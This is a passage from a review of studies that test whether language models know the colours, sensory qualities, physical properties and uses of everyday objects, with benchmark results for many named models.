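The leading models now seem to know the typical colours of objects, and some of the best evidence is a mistake that some of them make. In *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), researchers showed people and models images of objects with varying amounts of colour and asked what colour each object was in the image. When the image contained no colour, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.5-9B still named the object's usual colour in 15–25% of cases. They did not do this with plain shapes, which have no usual colour. Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never made this mistake. The models that failed associated apples with red so strongly that the association overrode the picture, which is nearly the opposite of RoBERTa's problem.

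Finer judgements about colour are harder. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, asked GPT-4 how strongly it associated 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice", with each of 71 shades. The prompts were text only and gave each shade as its web colour code (#FFFFFF is white). GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.71 with people's, or 0.73 when the researchers averaged ten answers, against a human ceiling of 0.93. A text-only Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters reached 0.39.

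GPT-4 did worst on concepts that people associate with many shades, such as "bird". People also agreed least about those concepts, but their disagreement doesn't explain the whole gap, since the ceiling already allows for it. The ratings were still useful for choosing chart colours. Mukherjee and colleagues picked colours for bar charts using ratings from a version of GPT-4 that also saw the shades. People who had to guess which bar stood for which concept were right 81% of the time, compared with 66% for an earlier group whose charts used colours picked from human ratings.

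How alike two objects seem also depends on their properties, and text carries some of that information. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the choices people made when asked to pick the odd one out of three pictured objects. The internal states of Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, predicted the choice 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for an older method based on word co-occurrence and 33% for guessing.

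The evidence that models lack knowledge of size, weight and softness is older. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still lists all three as things models lack knowledge of, but the four studies it cites for this date from 2022 and 2023. They cover models like OPT-175B and the first GPT-4, so they can't establish that GPT-5.4 or its successors fail. An easy way to find out would be to test a current model on Li and colleagues' weight pairs, with the questions asked in words. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested 30 newer models on questions about the senses in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, and a later section discusses their comparison of text-only and multimodal models.

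One recent study suggests that weight remains a weak point, though it tested models that control robots. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) covers seven vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The researchers used probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations) and found mass, fragility, friction and size harder to recover than category, material or even price. In 23 tasks they also changed only an object's weight, and the six models they ran did not reliably adjust their movements.

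## Do language models describe sensory and bodily concepts as people do?

Sensory norms are people's ratings of how strongly they experience a concept through each sense. A lemon, for example, has a taste, a smell and a weight in the hand, but hardly any sound. Several studies have compared models' ratings with these norms.

### Ratings for 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models with two sets of norms, which are people's ratings of English words. The two sets share 4,442 words. The Lancaster norms record how strongly people experience a word through movements of five parts of the body and through six senses, including interoception, the perception of what goes on inside the body, such as hunger. The Glasgow norms cover qualities such as valence (how good or bad the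 thing is), arousal (how exciting or calming it is), size and concreteness. Xu and colleagues used seven Glasgow dimensions and called them non-sensorimotor because people rated them without being asked about a sense or body part, although they accept that a feeling such as excitement may involve the body.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also trained on images. When given the instructions written for people, the models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience a word by sensing or moving, so the researchers instead asked how strongly "human beings" experience it. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts people's reports, and text contains many such reports.

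GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for both valence and concreteness, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for hand and arm movements. To judge these figures, Xu and colleagues correlated the ratings of pairs of people who had rated the same words, and the ratings from each run of a model with those of each person. They counted a model as matching people when they found no evidence that it agreed with individuals less than individuals agreed with each other.

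The four models matched people in 16 of 28 cases on the seven non-sensorimotor dimensions, 4 of 24 on the six senses, and 2 of 20 on the five kinds of movement. All six matches on the senses and movement came from GPT-4, which also matched people on every non-sensorimotor dimension. On sight, touch and hand movement, GPT-4 agreed with individual people better than they agreed with one another, and it fell far short only on hearing. The paper's title therefore describes GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini 1.0 Pro much better than it describes GPT-4.

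A model that answers like the average person will agree with each individual better than two individuals agree with each other, because one person's ratings are noisy. Matching people in this sense is therefore a fairly low bar, and failing the test is more informative than passing it.

### Comparing whole patterns of ratings

A model could do reasonably well on each dimension and still combine them wrongly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) checks for this by comparing which words lie close together for people and for the model. Suppose people and two models rate three words for smell and taste, from 0 to 5.

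| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta (smell, taste) | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 2 |
| Noodles (smell, taste) | 2, 5 | 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Rose (smell, taste) | 5, 0 | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| Distance from pasta to noodles | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Distance from pasta to rose | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Distance from noodles to rose | 5.8 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Each word becomes a point whose coordinates are its ratings. In people's ratings, the distance from pasta to rose is √((3 − 5)² + (5 − 0)²) = √29, or about 5.4. RSA then correlates the rank order of the model's distances with that of people's distances. Model A's three distances are in the same order as people's, so its correlation is 1, even though most of its ratings differ from theirs. In Model B's ratings, pasta is nearer to rose than to noodles, and the correlation is 0.5.

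Xu and colleagues ran this comparison between each model and each individual rater. OpenAI's two models were about 0.21 less similar to people on movement than on the non-sensorimotor dimensions, but only about 0.02 less similar on the senses. For Google's two models, similarity dropped by more than 0.2 on both the senses and movement, and by about the same amount on each. Neither family shows the steady decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor dimensions that the paper's summary describes.

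### Why movement might score lowest

Xu and colleagues suggest that scores on movement may be low because writers describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. In support of the second explanation, they cite evidence that damage to the brain's motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words.

People may also disagree more about movement than about the senses. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, collected ratings for 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences, because a word like "table" on its own could mean furniture or rows of figures. A typical participant's ratings correlated with the average of the other participants' ratings at about 0.64 for the senses and about 0.47 for movement. GPT-4's correlations with people ranged from 0.45 to 0.75 and were also higher for the senses.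 Trott and Bergen mention lower human agreement as one possible explanation for this difference.

Disagreement among raters probably accounts for a good part of GPT-4's weakness on movement. In the comparison with pairs of people, which allows for such disagreement, GPT-4 fell only slightly short on movements of the foot, mouth and torso. GPT-3.5 and Google's two models mostly fell much further behind, so disagreement can't fully explain their weakness.

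### Judging how alike two sensations are

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable result with some of the same models. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three examples of people's judgements, then asked each model to rate the similarity of two sensations from 0 to 1. The models received the stimuli as text, with colours written as web codes and tones as frequencies.

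| Sensation | Best correlation with people | Model | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 | 0.95 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 | not reported |
| Colour | 0.84 | GPT-4 | not reported |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 | 0.63 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 | not reported |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 | not reported |

The score for consonants is low but close to the human ceiling, which is itself low because people don't agree much about which consonants sound alike. There is no ceiling to compare with for taste and timbre, so noisy human data could explain some of the shortfall.

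The models' pitch ratings reflected more than the distance between tones. Western listeners hear two tones an octave apart as more alike than tones slightly closer together, and the models' similarity ratings also rose at exactly the octave. Marjieh and colleagues had collected the human pitch data themselves and published it only recently, so the models could not have recalled it. To test whether the models were looking up frequencies in memorised tables of musical notes, the researchers shifted each frequency by a tenth of a semitone so that it no longer matched any note. GPT-4's correlation with the human data was then 0.95, slightly higher than before.

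This rules out the lookup table, but a model can still work out that one frequency is twice another, and in music theory a ratio of two to one is an octave. GPT-4 mentioned octaves in its explanations for 10 of the 13 pairs with that ratio. For colour, the researchers tested GPT-4 without the numbers. The correlation was 0.79 when colour names replaced the codes, and 0.53 with only the words that people associate with each colour. So GPT-4 did not need arithmetic on the codes to do well on colour.

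These results are consistent with the poor scores on the Lancaster norms. Pitch, loudness and colour have standard measurements, and a great deal of text explains how people perceive them. Timbre, the quality that distinguishes an oboe from a violin, has no such standard scale, and the models did worst on it. Marjieh and colleagues reasonably treat their figures as a lower bound on how much information about perception can be extracted from language. The colour scores do not show how a model stores colours internally, which a later section covers.

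### Concepts from word prediction alone

Xu, Zhang and colleagues, whose work on odd-one-out choices the previous section described, make the stronger claim that human-like concepts can emerge purely from predicting text. They used base models, mainly the text-only Llama 3 70B, which they gave a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. After 24 worked examples, it produced the exact word 89% of the time.

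They then used the model's internal state just before it named the concept to estimate how people rate things within a category, such as how fast a cheetah is compared with other animals. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation between these estimates and people's ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.95 between two halves of the human raters. The estimates were least accurate for the age of clothing.

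The model's errors on the odd-one-out task were concentrated where people chose by colour or texture. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried to reconstruct people's similarity judgements from the model's states, the largest gaps were again in colour, followed by texture and shape. Writers often compare animals by speed but seldom describe how a surface looks or feels. The study therefore supports the view that word prediction captures much of how concepts relate, and it suggests that text leaves out some information about colour, texture and shape.

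Xu, Zhang and colleagues add that a model produces text token by token and need not draw on these states when it writes. It could therefore contain human-like information about a concept and still describe it differently from how people do.

### Listing properties and rating them

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, compared these two abilities in 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They focused on abstract words such as "justice" and "theory", which have no single object to perceive. According to theories of grounded cognition, people understand such words through experiences, feelings and social situations.

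In the listing task, which repeats an earlier experiment with people, researchers asked models for the four properties or situations that first come to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then sorted each property into one of four categories. The instructions used "sympathy" as an example, with "hug" (sensorimotor), "friends" (social), "joy" (internal state or emotion) and "sun" (verbal association). Each model repeated the task ten times, so each word has a share of properties in each category. If 12 of the 40 properties listed for "justice" concern feelings, its share for internal states is 30%. For each category, the researchers correlated each model's shares with people's across all the words, then averaged the four correlations.

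In the rating task, models scored 751 concrete and abstract nouns from 1 to 7 on each of 14 statements, such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The table's "People" column gives people's shares in the first two rows and the human ceiling in the rows for average correlations.

| | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing: share of internal states | 32.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 7.6% |
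| Listing: share of verbal associations | 26.0% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Listing: average correlation | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Rating: average correlation | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Rating: five sensory dimensions only | – | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Rating: movement only | – | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.12 |

Llama 3.1 70B scored highest on the listing task, with 0.38, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the rating task, with 0.76. On the listing task, all the models mentioned feelings less often than people do and relied more on verbal associations. They also resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Even where a model mentioned the senses about as often as people do, it attached them to different words.

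The rating results partly update the 2023 findings. Leading models now rate the sensory side of words very well but are still weak on movement, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored slightly below zero. This test had only one movement dimension, self-motion, so it is much weaker evidence than the ratings for five body parts in the Lancaster norms.

### Why the two tasks come apart

Rating a concept is easier than listing its properties in that the question names the dimension, so a model only has to judge, for example, how closely "justice" is tied to emotion. When it lists properties, the prompt does not mention feelings, and the model must choose four items from everything it could say. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have the information but, when generating freely, do not use it as people do.

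They checked several other explanations. The two tasks used different sets of words, but on the 93 words and the categories they shared, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. Asking for eight or twelve properties, in case feelings came later in the list, raised the best score among the three leading models only to 0.35. Telling models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the word lowered all three scores. Telling them to write the first things an ordinary person would associate with the word raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.27 to 0.34 but did not help GPT-5.4.

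That last result suggests that some of the gap comes from how chatbots learn to answer. Post-training, the later stage that rewards accurate and helpful replies, may push a model towards definitions and away from spontaneous answers. Consistent with this, both base models scored higher than their instruction-tuned versions on the same prompt, with 0.45 against 0.36 for Qwen3 8B and 0.41 against 0.37 for Gemma 3 4B. But the base models needed three worked examples to do the task at all, and Chlapanis and colleagues found that the choice of examples could shift a base model's answers by 6 to 8 percentage points towards one category. Both base models still listed far too many verbal associations, so post-training explains at most part of the gap.

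Larger models do better on the rating task but not on the listing task. On the sensory dimensions of the rating task, Gemma 3 scored −0.09 with 4 billion parameters and 0.70 with 27 billion, and Llama 3.1 scored −0.16 with 8 billion and 0.73 with 70 billion. Most of the small models already scored well on emotional and social dimensions. On the listing task, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.37, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model with 120 billion scored 0.20. Greater size seems to help models recover facts about the senses that text rarely mentions, without changing what they list.

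The human ceiling for the listing task probably overstates how well any model could do. It is a fair limit only if everyone works from the same words and the same coders sort the answers. The original 296 words were German, and the models worked from English translations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which labelled the models' properties, agreed with the researchers' labels on 67% of them, while two of the researchers agreed with each other on 69%. Replacing Gemini's labels with the researchers' changed the scores by only about 0.01, but neither set came from the coders who had labelled people's answers. Translation can't be the main cause of the gap between models and people, because a second listing experiment in English gave a best score of 0.37 against a ceiling of 0.92. Differences in coding may still explain some of the gap.

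Models did better on the 119 concrete words in the second experiment, but the best score was 0.53, again with a ceiling of 0.92. This looks like a smaller gap of the same kind, although Chlapanis and colleagues also say that the gap is specific to abstract concepts because models did better on concrete words.

### Features inside the models

If models have information about the senses and emotions but do not use it when listing, their internal activations should reflect it. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for this information in Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

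The researchers started with 425 nouns that earlier norms rate as strongly sensorimotor, emotional, social or abstract. For each noun, they had ten riddle-like sentences written that end in the noun, removed the noun, and recorded which features were active just before the model would have produced it. Features that responded to at least five nouns from one category became candidates. The researchers then tested whether each candidate's activity during a listing prompt correlated with people's ratings of the word. For most dimensions, the best feature's correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8, and in some cases it matched people's ratings more closely than the model's own stated ratings did. Correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time.

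Choosing the best of many features inflates the result a little, though luck alone would not produce a correlation of 0.6 over 751 words. A more serious problem is that the features are not specific to one concept. The example feature for self-motion responds to forceful or momentous events in general. When the researchers forced a feature to a high level in the 4-billion-parameter model, the model's lists shifted towards the matching category but did not become human-like. The shift shows that the feature affects what the model writes. Chlapanis and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because both models come from one family and a sparse autoencoder can miss information that a model has.

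### How much sensory information is in language?

A model that has never touched anything can rate touch well only if its training text contains the information. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply sensory experience is already embedded in language in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the 4,442-word study. They point out that if it is deeply embedded, the line between linguistic and bodily knowledge blurs.

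A cleaner measurement uses a system simple enough to rule out images. For *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected ratings on the same eleven senses and movements from native speakers of Mandarin. They then took word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that an older kind of model had learned from which words occur together in Chinese web pages and news. For each dimension they fitted a ridge regression, which predicts a rating as a weighted sum of the numbers in a word's vector and penalises large weights to avoid fitting noise. Every prediction was for a word left out of the fitting.

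The average correlation with people's ratings was 0.62, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. For taste, "breakfast" scored 3.0, while people rated it 4.5. For sensations inside the body, "longing" (牵挂) scored 3.6, while people rated it 4.2. A representational similarity analysis over all eleven dimensions gave 0.54, so the vectors also capture part of the overall structure of people's ratings.

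The regression predicted taste and smell ratings poorly, partly because more than 80% of the words scored below 1 on both, which left little variation to predict. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that taste and smell are harder to put into words than sight. Their data can't separate these causes. Their raters agreed least about movements of the head and torso, which fits the pattern Trott and Bergen found in English.

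These ratings depended on human data as well as the vectors, because the regression used people's ratings of thousands of other words to determine which numbers in the vectors matter. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) also used human ratings, to train GPT-4o-mini further, in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* Before this training, the model's ratings of how strongly people experience words by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. Training on ratings of English words raised its RSA score from 0.19 to 0.72 on a separate set of 1,572 words. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they also improved the model's ratings of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

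Since the extra training contained only words and numbers, GPT-4o-mini's poor starting score can't be due entirely to missing information. Part of the problem must have been turning the information it had into a rating. But the improvement depended on the format, since training on questions and answers instead of ratings helped much less. The human ratings also added some sensory knowledge, because the people who gave them had seen and touched the things they rated.

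People who have been blind from birth are the closest human comparison to language models, because much of what they know about colour must come from language. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do, and Marjieh and colleagues cite similar work on colour and appearance. But Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind learned about appearance mainly by inference and differed markedly from sighted people in their knowledge of colour. Both findings could be true if the studies tested different kinds of knowledge. For example, people may learn from conversation that orange is more like red than like blue more easily than they learn the colour of a particular animal, or the reverse.

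Blind people, however, learn from more than language. They can learn an object's shape by touch, and they have spent their lives handling things and moving among them. Their knowledge of appearance therefore shows that sight is not necessary for it, but not that language is sufficient. Llama 3 70B's largest gap was in colour, as blind people's knowledge might lead one to expect, but it also fell short on texture and shape, which a blind person can learn by touch.

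## Can language models work out what objects do and how they can be used?

A model can rate how strongly people experience a sponge by touch without knowing what a sponge can be used for. Psychologists have long suspected that people draw on bodily experience to judge an object's affordances, the actions its physical properties make possible. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) describes an early test of this idea, in which Glenberg and Robertson (2000) asked people to judge sentences about someone drying his feet with a towel, a shirt or his glasses. People saw that a shirt would work and glasses wouldn't, but Latent Semantic Analysis, a statistical language program of the time, did not distinguish the two. When Jones and colleagues repeated the test in 2022, BERT and RoBERTa also failed. The text-only GPT-3 treated the glasses as more surprising than the shirt,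 but distinguished them less clearly than people did.

### Two ways to strain tea

The best-known test of physical commonsense in text is *PIQA* (2019), by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues. Each question gives a goal and two solutions, only one of which is right. For example, a question might ask how to strain tea without a strainer and offer a cotton handkerchief and a plastic bag. The researchers prompted their question writers with instructions from the how-to site instructables.com to remind them of less typical uses of everyday things. People scored 95% and large models about 77%, according to *Ko-PIQA* (2025), which introduced a similar test in Korean.

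The best scores now match the human score. LLM Reference's *PIQA* page, which collects published results, lists 96.0% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which its developer, Baidu, tested after showing it five worked examples. The small open base models compared in *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, scored much lower, between about 76% and 82%. That is no better than Gopher, a text-only model with 280 billion parameters, which scored 81.8% in 2021.

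Text alone was therefore enough to get Gopher well above chance, and today's leading scores leave almost no gap that a lack of experience could explain. But PIQA's questions have been public since 2019, so a new model may have seen them in training. They also name every object involved, so a model that has read about straining tea through a handkerchief doesn't need to work out that cotton lets water through. *PROST*, a 2021 test of physical reasoning by Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, has the same weakness because it also names the objects.

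### The same questions in 131 languages

More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote *Global PIQA* (2025), which covers 141 languages and dialects. For the local part, native speakers wrote 100 two-option questions in each of 136 languages, and about 60% of these depend on local foods, customs or similar knowledge. The parallel part has 103 four-option questions on topics such as object properties, uses, space and time, which the researchers translated into 131 languages. The organisers set out to test physical commonsense but widened the scope after many contributors sent in questions about other kinds of everyday knowledge.

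For base models, the test compares the total log-probabilities of the solutions. Longer solutions usually have lower totals because they have more tokens, so the test divides each total by the solution's length in bytes. If a 40-byte solution has a log-probability of −24 and a 60-byte one has −30, their scores are −0.60 and −0.50, so the test selects the longer solution.

The researchers tested commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by prompting, and some averaged over 90% on both parts. The best open model in the comparison, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 82.4% on the parallel part, with 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for Sub-Saharan African languages. The languages below are among those where even the best model did badly on at least one part. The figures in brackets are corrected for guessing in the same way as the NEWTON scores, with chance at 25% on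 the parallel part and 50% on the local one.

| Language | Parallel questions, best model | Local questions, best model |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% (11%) | 65% (30%) |
| Idoma | 37% (16%) | 75% (50%) |
| Isoko | 60% (47%) | 96% (92%) |
| Urhobo | 66% (55%) | 89% (78%) |
| Lingala | 92% (89%) | 72% (44%) |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% (93%) | 76% (52%) |

The low parallel score for Ekpeye is probably due to models having barely learned the language. A lack of knowledge about objects can't explain it, because models answer the same questions correctly in other languages. Native speakers also had to correct Gemini's translations into Ekpeye far more heavily than those into any other language. Lingala and Plateau Malagasy show the opposite pattern, which suggests that models can read these languages but have learned less about daily life where people speak them. That comparison is rougher, though,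 because the local questions vary in difficulty from one language to another.

Translation can also change the physics in a question. At least 25 of the languages use the same verb for "dissolve" and "melt", which ruined a question about sugar.

A model can also score well on two-option questions while getting little of the reasoning right. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2026) uses 356 five-sentence stories in Italian, standard Basque and western Basque. In one, George fills a glass with water, puts it in the microwave and turns it on, the water gets hot, and he adds a tea bag. One implausible version swaps the first two sentences, so that George fills the glass when it is already in the microwave. Another replaces a sentence so that the water gets cold.

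The model first had to classify a story as plausible or implausible. If the story was implausible, the model then had to identify the conflicting sentences and finally choose the physical state involved from a list of 14, such as temperature, location or wetness. A story counted at each stage only if the model had passed the previous one. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of stories, out of the 239 implausible ones.

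| Model and language | Judged implausible | Also found the conflict | Also named the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, Italian | 220 | 156 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, standard Basque | 200 | 114 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, western Basque | 172 | 85 | 42 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B, Italian | 214 | 144 | 96 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B, standard Basque | 195 | 115 | 73 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B, western Basque | 194 | 112 | 67 |

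In standard Basque, Llama rejected 200 of the implausible stories but identified the conflict in only 114 of them. Its overall accuracy on the first stage was 84.8%, but a model that called every story implausible would score 67%. Both models did worse on stories with swapped sentences than on stories with replaced ones. Each sentence in a swapped story is ordinary by itself, so a model has to keep track of details such as where a glass is and what is in it.

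The last column probably understates what the models know, because more than one of the 14 labels can seem to fit a conflict, and there is no human baseline for how often people would choose the official one. The comparison between dialects also favours Latxa, a model trained further on Basque. Bengoetxea and colleagues used a Latxa model to convert the stories into western Basque, so the text was close to Latxa's own style.

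### Scenarios built from pairs

In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, both the contexts and the target sentences come in minimal pairs, as in the earlier example of the cup. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. A model must assign "The piano is right of Ali" a higher probability after the left turn than after the right turn, and the reverse for "The piano is left of Ali". It earns half a point for each correct comparison, so a model that guesses or ignores the context scores 50%.

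The researchers made 4,374 items in 11 domains from sentence templates, filling each template with five sets of names, objects and places. Several domains deal with what objects do. In one template, someone's item is either fabric or a liquid, and the question is whether the person can fold it or pour it. In another, someone drops or lifts an object, which moves towards the ground or away from it. The researchers tested 20 open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, and 1,262 people rated how plausible the combinations were.

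| | People | Best model | Average of the 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 0.95 | 0.80 | – |
| Social interactions (easiest for models) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Spatial relations (hardest for models) | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Falcon-40B-Instruct was the best model overall. Many of the people tested wrongly accepted that a bakery north of Chao is south of Chao once Chao has turned round.

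Some of the models' success seems to come from word association. They did better on the parts of the test where a much cruder method also did well. That method adds up the word vectors in a context and in a target, then measures how similar the two totals are. People's scores didn't follow that pattern. Replacing only the names, objects and places also changed some models' scores by up to 7 points, which suggests that small gaps between models on this kind of test mean little.

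Models scored higher in nearly all cases when tested with log-probabilities than with prompts. Some models gave the same plausibility rating to every combination, and such ties earn half a point. Without those half points, Llama 3 70B, the best model when asked for ratings, would have scored 59%.

These results date from 2024 and cover no commercial models, so they are a poor guide to what GPT-5.4 can do. The leading models now answer most of the parallel questions in *Global PIQA* correctly. This partly updates the 2024 results, because the question writers drew on EWoK and PROST, among other tests. But the questions are not minimal pairs, so a 90% score on them would not translate directly into a score on EWoK.

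### Sweeping the floor with a wig

Asking for something that people rarely do also makes recall less useful. Yiu and colleagues (2023) asked children, adults and models how they would draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, including in most writing, but only the teapot has a round edge to trace. Adults chose the suitable object 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%. Yiu and colleagues took this as a sign that learning from text may not be enough for inventing tools. Gjerde and colleagues point out that the gap between adults and children was larger than the gap between children and GPT-4, yet nobody concludes from it that children can't do the task.

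Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new tasks with harder options. In each task, the usual tool is missing and the options are two objects associated with it, one irrelevant object, and one object that isn't associated with the tool but would work. For example, the options for taking a hot cake out of the oven without mittens are a saucepan lid, a chef's hat, a balloon and a beach towel. A second version offered nine objects, of which four were associated with the tool, four were irrelevant and one was suitable. A third version showed the original four objects as pictures. The table gives the percentage of right answers. The 296 people who took part were divided among the three versions.

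| | Four objects in words | Nine objects in words | Four objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, assessing each object first | 86.0 | – | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assessing each object first | 81.0 | – | 59.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 32.3 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | – |

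A model could take a shortcut by avoiding anything associated with the missing tool and guessing among the remaining objects. With four objects, this would leave two, for an expected score of 50%. With nine, it would leave five, for an expected score of 20%, so GPT-4o's 71.0% on the nine-object version is good evidence that it took the objects' properties into account.

The models' explanations support the same conclusion. When asked what to use to carry water without a glass, GPT-3.5 rejected a swimming cap, explaining that it keeps water out. GPT-4o chose the cap every time, explaining that the same material would keep water in if the cap were held upside down. For sweeping a floor without a broom, GPT-4o always chose a wig because the hair would work like bristles, while GPT-3.5 never chose it.

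Both GPT models did very badly on a question about how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The intended answer is a ruler, which 80% of people chose. The models mostly chose a peeler, and their responses described a ruler as not sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that you may need to have handled such things to know that a thin, hard edge goes through soft food. People who doubt text-only learning would predict this kind of gap, but this is one question out of 20. It would be worth retesting on a current model, since all the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

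### Twenty questions about a hidden object

The wig task still identifies one of the objects as a wig. *Affordance 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the object's name. The player sees eight possible uses, such as "conduct heat", "store liquid" or "pierce through", exactly one of which is the correct answer for a hidden object. It can ask up to 20 yes/no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface before naming the use. It may not ask what the object is for or what kind of thing it is.

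The open model Qwen3-14B plays two other roles in the game. In one, it rejects questions that break the rules, and ends the game as a loss after three rejections in a row. In the other, it is given the object and a list of its properties, and answers the questions. These answers agreed with people's on 93.4% of 300 sample questions. The researchers left out uses that depend on hidden workings, so players never have to deduce from a microwave's shape that it heats food. The full set has 1,009 games, with 454 objects and 59 uses.

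The last column below shows what happened when the researchers gave the models written rules about which properties make which uses possible.

| Player | Games solved | Average questions in solved games | Games solved with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2% | 10.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9% | 18.5 | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4% | 17.3 | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3% | 16.9 | 37.9% |
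| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.5% | 18.8 | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 14.5 | 32.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 34.9% | 17.2 | 35.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.8% | 16.9 | 31.2% |
| Eight small open models | 14.9–27.4% | 8.6–18.6 | 28.0–33.7% |
| A fixed list of 20 common questions | 24.8% | 20.0 | – |

Guessing would solve 12.5%. Most of the small models did about as well as the fixed list, which uses the same questions in every game.

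The gap between people and models is large but uncertain. The human score comes from five student volunteers who played 30% of the games. The models could write at most 512 tokens per turn, which may have left reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro little room for reasoning. GPT-5-mini lost 36.4% of its games because of rejected questions, and it solved 35.8% of the rest. The comparison did not include newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

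Models did best on uses that follow from one property. They solved 55.2% of the games about conducting heat, which mostly depends on whether the object is metal, but only 3.8% of those about sinking in water, where material, hollowness and absorbency all matter. The second score is well below what guessing would achieve, so the models must have systematically chosen wrong answers.

### How much a question tells you

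Jiang and colleagues also measured how much each question narrowed the choice. For each of the eight uses they took ten typical objects and, after every answer, counted how many still fitted everything the player had learned. A use's share of all the objects remaining is b(a). The information gain of question t compares the shares after the answer with those before it, adding up over the uses:

IGₜ = Σ bₜ(a) × log₂( bₜ(a) / bₜ₋₁(a) )

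Suppose all eight uses start with an equal share of 1/8, and an answer rules out four of them and leaves the others at 1/4 each. Each remaining use contributes 1/4 × log₂ 2 = 1/4, so the gain is 1 bit. Two more answers that each halved the remaining uses would leave one. Real answers split the uses less evenly. Suppose the object turns out to be metal, and ten, six and four of the typical objects for three of the uses are metal but none for the other five. The new shares are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the gain is 0.5 × log₂ 4 + 0.3 × log₂ 2.4 + 0.2 × log₂ 1.6, or about 1.5 bits. If the answer changes none of the shares, the gain is zero.

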